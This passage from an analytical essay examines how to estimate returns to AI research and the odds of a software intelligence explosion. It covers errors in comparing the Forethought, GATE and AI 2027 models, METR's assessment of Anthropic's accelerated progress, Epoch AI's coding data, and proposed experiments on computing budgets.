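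How much of this applies to AI research depends on which field it resembles. Jones suggests that superintelligence could speed up progress enormously where nearly all the work is thinking, as in pure mathematics or software design, but much less where experiments dominate, as in drug development or particle physics. AI research involves both, so modelling it as ordinary software design leaves out the need for experiments, which is the main obstacle to an explosion.

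Jones also uses "returns" to mean progress per dollar, which rises whenever AI improves. In the other models, this rise is growth in research input, E, and it can happen while r stays the same.

### Errors that distort the comparison

Changing the unit used to measure software can move r across the threshold of 1. The acceleration exponent is safer because its sign stays the same if the modeller converts research input correctly, though its size changes. If software were measured in training efficiency, which is closer to the units of the other models, the values in Forethought's row would double, running from +0.10 to −1.40.

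The same mistake is easy to make with *AI 2027*. Each doubling of its progress multiplier takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, which corresponds to an exponent of +0.5. This exponent applies to doublings of research speed, so it can't be compared directly with Forethought's starting value, which is a tenth as large but applies to doublings of software. If software has to double four times for research speed to double once, as it roughly does for taste in the successor model, the comparable figure is only about +0.12. When two models have exponents many times apart but similar forecasts in calendar time, the exponents may be measured per doubling of different things.

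Comparing models at the same share of the distance to their ceilings, which the table above makes easy to do, can also mislead. At 75%, *GATE* slows less, with an exponent of −0.41 against Forethought's −0.70. But in *GATE*, the 75% point is only three orders of magnitude above the software of 2025. The same improvement takes Forethought's median run 27% of the way to its ceiling, where the exponent is about −0.04. If two models swap places when the horizontal axis changes from shares to orders of magnitude, the positions of their ceilings explain much of the difference.

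People also confuse the speed of progress with its acceleration. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts for AI that can replace all human AI researchers to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after learning of METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. This estimate is evidence about the size of the initial speed-up, and a larger one brings every later milestone closer, but it doesn't directly measure the exponent. On a logarithmic chart of software, a one-off speed-up makes the line steeper, while a positive exponent makes it keep bending upwards.

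Progress can also be fast when the exponent is negative. With chips and staff held constant, METR's simplified version of the successor model has a negative exponent for every combination of published parameters. The most favourable combination gives −0.07, and the midpoints of the ranges give about −0.6. Yet in most simulations, software becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035. In this model, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and the human workforce doubles each year. Forethought's results assume no new chips, so anyone who compares the two sets of results directly will mistake the effects of more hardware and people for better returns.

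Some other errors are quick to check for:

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Copying φ between papers | φ means β in *GATE* but 1 − β in Jones. A φ of 0.112 would become a β of 0.888, about eight times as large. |
| Counting capability twice | Adding taste with m = 0.25 to Forethought's r, which already includes capability, raises the starting exponent from +0.05 to about +0.13. |
| Treating a quoted r as the effective return | *GATE*'s r of 1.25 suggests an exponent of +0.03, but the ceiling factor makes it −0.08 from the first day. |
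| Matching r but not λ | *GATE* and the compute-centric framework both use 1.25. Without ceilings, their exponents are +0.03 and +0.12. |
| Treating Amdahl's law as a single formula | If AI does 75% of tasks with unlimited productivity, research labour rises 4-fold in METR's model, 16-fold with Jones's typical bottlenecks and 64-fold with Davidson's. |

The last row assumes that people initially did all the research. In METR's version, extra output on one task can't make up for less on another, so the only gain comes from people moving to the tasks that remain. The other two versions allow some substitution, so their gains are larger, and the difference grows as more tasks are automated. When 90% of tasks are automated, METR's figure is 10 and the other two are 100 and 1,000. A modeller who cites Amdahl's law as a limit on takeoff therefore has to give the elasticity of substitution as well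 as the share of tasks that AI can't do.

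## Checking the assumed returns against measured progress

A company could test whether returns are falling by recording its software efficiency, research staff and experiment compute over the same years. A log-log chart of efficiency against cumulative research input is roughly a straight line with slope r if r is constant, and bends downwards if r is falling. To test whether capability raises research output, the company could compare researchers who have a better AI with researchers who don't, using the same number of chips for each group. Faster progress alone wouldn't answer either question, because the pace depends on both returns and research input.

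### Two explanations for the same acceleration

Suppose a company's software has been tripling in efficiency each year, and its growth rate doubles over the next year, so the software improves 4.9-fold. The table gives two explanations that produce exactly the same curve under the standard law of motion, with λ at 0.6. In the second, r falls by the same amount each time software efficiency doubles.

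| | Steady returns | Falling returns |
|---|---|---|
| r at the start of the year | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| r at the end of the year | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Growth in research input during the year | 12-fold | 20-fold |
| Acceleration exponent afterwards, if research input grows in step with software | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Length of each later doubling, relative to the one before | 0.93 | 1.32 |

With steady returns, harder ideas alone would have slowed progress by a factor of 2.2 over the year. For the speed to double instead, E^λ has to rise 4.4-fold, which requires 12 times the research input. With falling returns, harder ideas alone would have slowed progress by a factor of 3, so E^λ has to rise sixfold and research input 20-fold.

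The last two rows assume that r stays at its year-end value. Progress then keeps accelerating in one case and slows sharply in the other, although a year of efficiency data looks the same in both. A forecaster would have to know whether research input grew 12-fold or 20-fold to tell the cases apart, and outsiders can't measure it nearly that precisely.

### What outsiders can measure

The best attempt for language models comes from Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They used OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers after November 2022. Computing spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled. From OpenAI's budget, they guessed that computing makes up about two-thirds of research input. In continuous growth rates, that gives:

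r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This value applies when computing power and staff grow together. If computing power stops growing, only labour's third of the input still grows, and r drops to about 0.3. Forethought deducts only a quarter for the same problem. Applying Forethought's increases for better capabilities and for improvements after the main training run would bring r from 0.3 back up to about 0.9.

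Ho and Whitfill also measured research input by counting published papers on language processing, as the older estimates for computer vision did. With this measure, the whole 90% range for r was above 1. Two reasonable measures of research input therefore put r on opposite sides of the threshold for the same kind of software, but the paper-based figure also falls below 1 after the same two-thirds reduction for fixed computing power.

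Neither measure counts everyone who contributed. For example, language models use residual connections, an idea that owes much to work on computer vision, and OpenAI's researchers draw on academic papers. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would lower the measured growth of research input and raise the estimate of r.

Efficiency is also hard to measure. Epoch AI warned in February 2026 that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of efficiency gains by nearly a factor of ten. It also suspects that most software progress comes from better data, and that much of the measured gain comes from a few algorithmic changes that help more at larger scales. The second possibility matters most for Forethought's model, because its deduction for a fixed scale of hardware might then be too small. Nobody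 has yet separated the two effects well enough to estimate the size of that error.

### Anthropic's faster progress

The evidence that most changed forecasts in 2026 is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

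Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The index measures all progress, including progress from larger training runs, mostly on tasks with checkable answers. It can therefore help check assumptions such as the progress multipliers in *AI 2027*, but not r.

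METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the assessment, METR judged that changes in the growth of training compute couldn't explain the speed-up, but the public version omits the evidence. In the finding closest to a test of returns, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR itself cautions that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. A modeller can reasonably treat the reported finding as a mild reason to doubt an early collapse in returns, but can't derive a value of β from it.

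### From a doubled pace to research input

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than twice the research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before, because it is only one source of AI progress. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and only labour has sped up, labour must speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas have also been getting harder to find at the faster pace, so Cotra raises the figure to perhaps 10, but stresses that it is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

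The agreement between 10 and 12 doesn't test diminishing returns, because Cotra assumed them to get from the first figure to the second. A smaller increase in labour would be enough if returns were higher. If they were lower, Anthropic would have needed more than a 10-fold increase in labour, or growth in some other input too.

Growth in experiment compute could explain part of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become much faster would buy them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, doubling both inputs doubles the speed of research, and labour accounts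 for 55% of the gain on a log scale.

This doesn't contradict METR's judgement about training compute, since a company can expand its experiments without enlarging its main training runs. But experiment compute was already growing before October 2025, so it helps explain an acceleration only if it has grown faster since then. Knowing the growth rates before and after that date would do much to resolve the disagreement. It would also help estimate r, because a given amount of progress implies lower returns if experiments expanded along with labour.

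### The AI Futures Project's response

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's estimate into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7, roughly the result of attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI. That put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their successor model had also badly underestimated the speed-up. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive set, it had given less than a 4% chance of one that large by November 2026.

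The update kept the model and discarded the simulated runs that didn't match. In the remaining runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. The date moves later if the runs must also show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because AI's contribution then grows more slowly than it does in most runs that reach 1.7 by November. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Overall, the update's forecasters all settled on 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

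Discarding runs doesn't identify which assumption was wrong. Taste might rise faster with effective compute than the forecasters thought, AI coding might contribute more, or β might be lower. Any of these could produce a speed-up of 1.7 in November, but each would lead to a different takeoff afterwards. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. Because the observed speed-up was so unlikely under the old parameters, the surviving runs probably come from the edges of the parameter ranges, where the forecasters had the least evidence.

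### How much more code, and how much more research?

Coding is easier to observe than research. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 changes made to OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026, focusing on 41 core collaborators. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make each change without AI. Epoch AI then added up each collaborator's estimated hours for each day.

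| Quarter | Working days in the data | Share with more than 24 hours' worth of unassisted work |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 8.2% |

The first row amounts to only two days of work, so the jump after the end of 2025 is more informative than the rise from 2% to 8%. The three AI judges largely agreed on which changes were bigger, but for the typical change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the totals as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something else.

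The Codex data are evidence about coding labour, which is L in the AI Futures Model, and they support the assumption that L is growing quickly. A separate parameter sets how much a given rise in L speeds up research, and a count of merged code can't determine its value.

Kwa (2026) tried to bridge that gap for Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If researchers spent half their time coding and the rest of their work has not sped up, the simplest formula implies that each researcher is √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. This estimate barely changes when Kwa varies how well code can substitute for other work. But it falls to about 2 if AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, a rough guess from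 an earlier METR study. Kwa's final estimate is 2.5. With Greenblatt's weights, 2.8 times the labour would make research and development as a whole 1.77 times as fast.

The same calculation suggests a limit on how severely research tasks can bottleneck one another. If coding and other research work were very strong complements, researchers with fast AI coders would spend their time on everything else, and code output couldn't have risen eightfold. An elasticity of substitution of 0.3 would require AI to make coding 114 times faster while researchers spent only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa considers anything below 0.5 implausible. Davidson's two-thirds for cognitive tasks passes this test, and Jones's typical value of one half is at the limit. The test assumes that researchers divide their time to get the most research done, but some may write extra code because it has become easy or fun.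 It also covers only the tasks that people do, so it doesn't show whether labour can substitute for experiment compute.

Surveys of staff give higher numbers and deserve less weight. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output. Todd reports Greenblatt's own estimate as about 1.6 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and coarse questions. A modeller who calibrates the initial speed-up to such surveys could easily start with more than twice the true increase in labour.

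### Checkable tasks and research judgement

METR's measurements of time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete, cover a much wider range of models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated them with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. This trend is mainly evidence about when automation will arrive. It can't identify the returns to research, because AI companies' spending, staff and use of AI have all grown over the same period.

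One explanation of the fast trend doesn't require returns to change. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about a previous update that put growth at about tenfold a year, attributes the trend to companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that kind of training took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Epoch AI likewise dates an acceleration in several capability measures to the first reasoning models in 2024, and suggests that the acceleration may be limited to tasks whose answers a computer can check.

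AI does noticeably worse on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. Earlier, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave the two leading models an average of 65% on a collection of such tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects.

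These results are the closest public evidence on research taste, and they count against a model in which AI already has the taste of a good researcher. But takeoff in the AI Futures Model depends on how quickly taste improves, and tests made within a few weeks of each other can't measure that. Hong's results also point to a problem with estimating the rate of improvement from general benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, but neither met the employee standard, so a top index score doesn't guarantee good work on real tasks.

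### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill propose three experiments, arguing that researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and messy historical data and would now learn more by experimenting.

| Experiment | What it would measure | Assumption it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets | Research output with less computing power | How well thinking can replace experiments |
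| Try new algorithms in small training runs, then in larger ones | How often small tests predict large ones | How much computing power a useful experiment needs |
| Vary algorithms and training data separately | The share of software progress that comes from data | Whether AI researchers could keep up past progress without new data |

The first two depend on each other. Ho and Whitfill cite earlier work by Whitfill and Wu in which labour and computing power look like substitutes, but become very strong complements when the analysis assumes that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the largest training runs. The second experiment would show which assumption is closer to the truth, but a full test needs enough chips for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

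Random assignment would also work for the other inputs. A company could add people or AI agents to some teams but not others, keeping computing budgets unchanged, to learn how much the extra labour speeds up research. Giving the same budget to researchers with different track records would measure the value of taste, which Kokotajlo and Lifland had to estimate from interviews with a handful of people. Ho and Whitfill mention an easier check, which is to use past data to see whether software progress comes mostly from the companies with the most computing power or from the same few researchers again and again.

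The size of the change matters a great deal. Suppose labour and computing power start with equal shares, and a company cuts a team's computing power while leaving its staff alone. The standard two-input formula predicts these levels of research output, before any penalty for crowding:

| Elasticity | Half the computing power | A tenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Forethought) | 71% | 32% | 10% |
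| 0.8 | 70% | 27% | 5% |
| 0.67 | 69% | 23% | 3% |

Halving the computing budget would measure computing power's present share fairly well, but it could hardly distinguish an elasticity of 1 from one of two-thirds, a difference that changes the speed-up at full automation more than threefold. A useful trial therefore needs to cut the budget at least tenfold, and preferably a hundredfold. It would also have to run long enough for researchers to adapt to small experiments, and end by testing their best ideas at full scale, since ideas that work only in small runs don't improve frontier software.

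One commenter on Ho and Whitfill's article would rather study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as the amount of data it needs to learn and poor generalisation. That would improve forecasts of when AI can automate research, but progress after automation would still depend on r and on the supply of experiments.

There appear to be no published trials that randomly assign computing budgets or team sizes to AI researchers. In the closest completed experiment, from early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade the use of AI on individual tasks in open-source software. Developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but on average it made them about 20% slower. The result is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness but is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. According to Kwa, developers have since become so unwilling to work without AI that METR could not run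 a similar trial. A trial of computing budgets would avoid that obstacle because every researcher could keep using AI.
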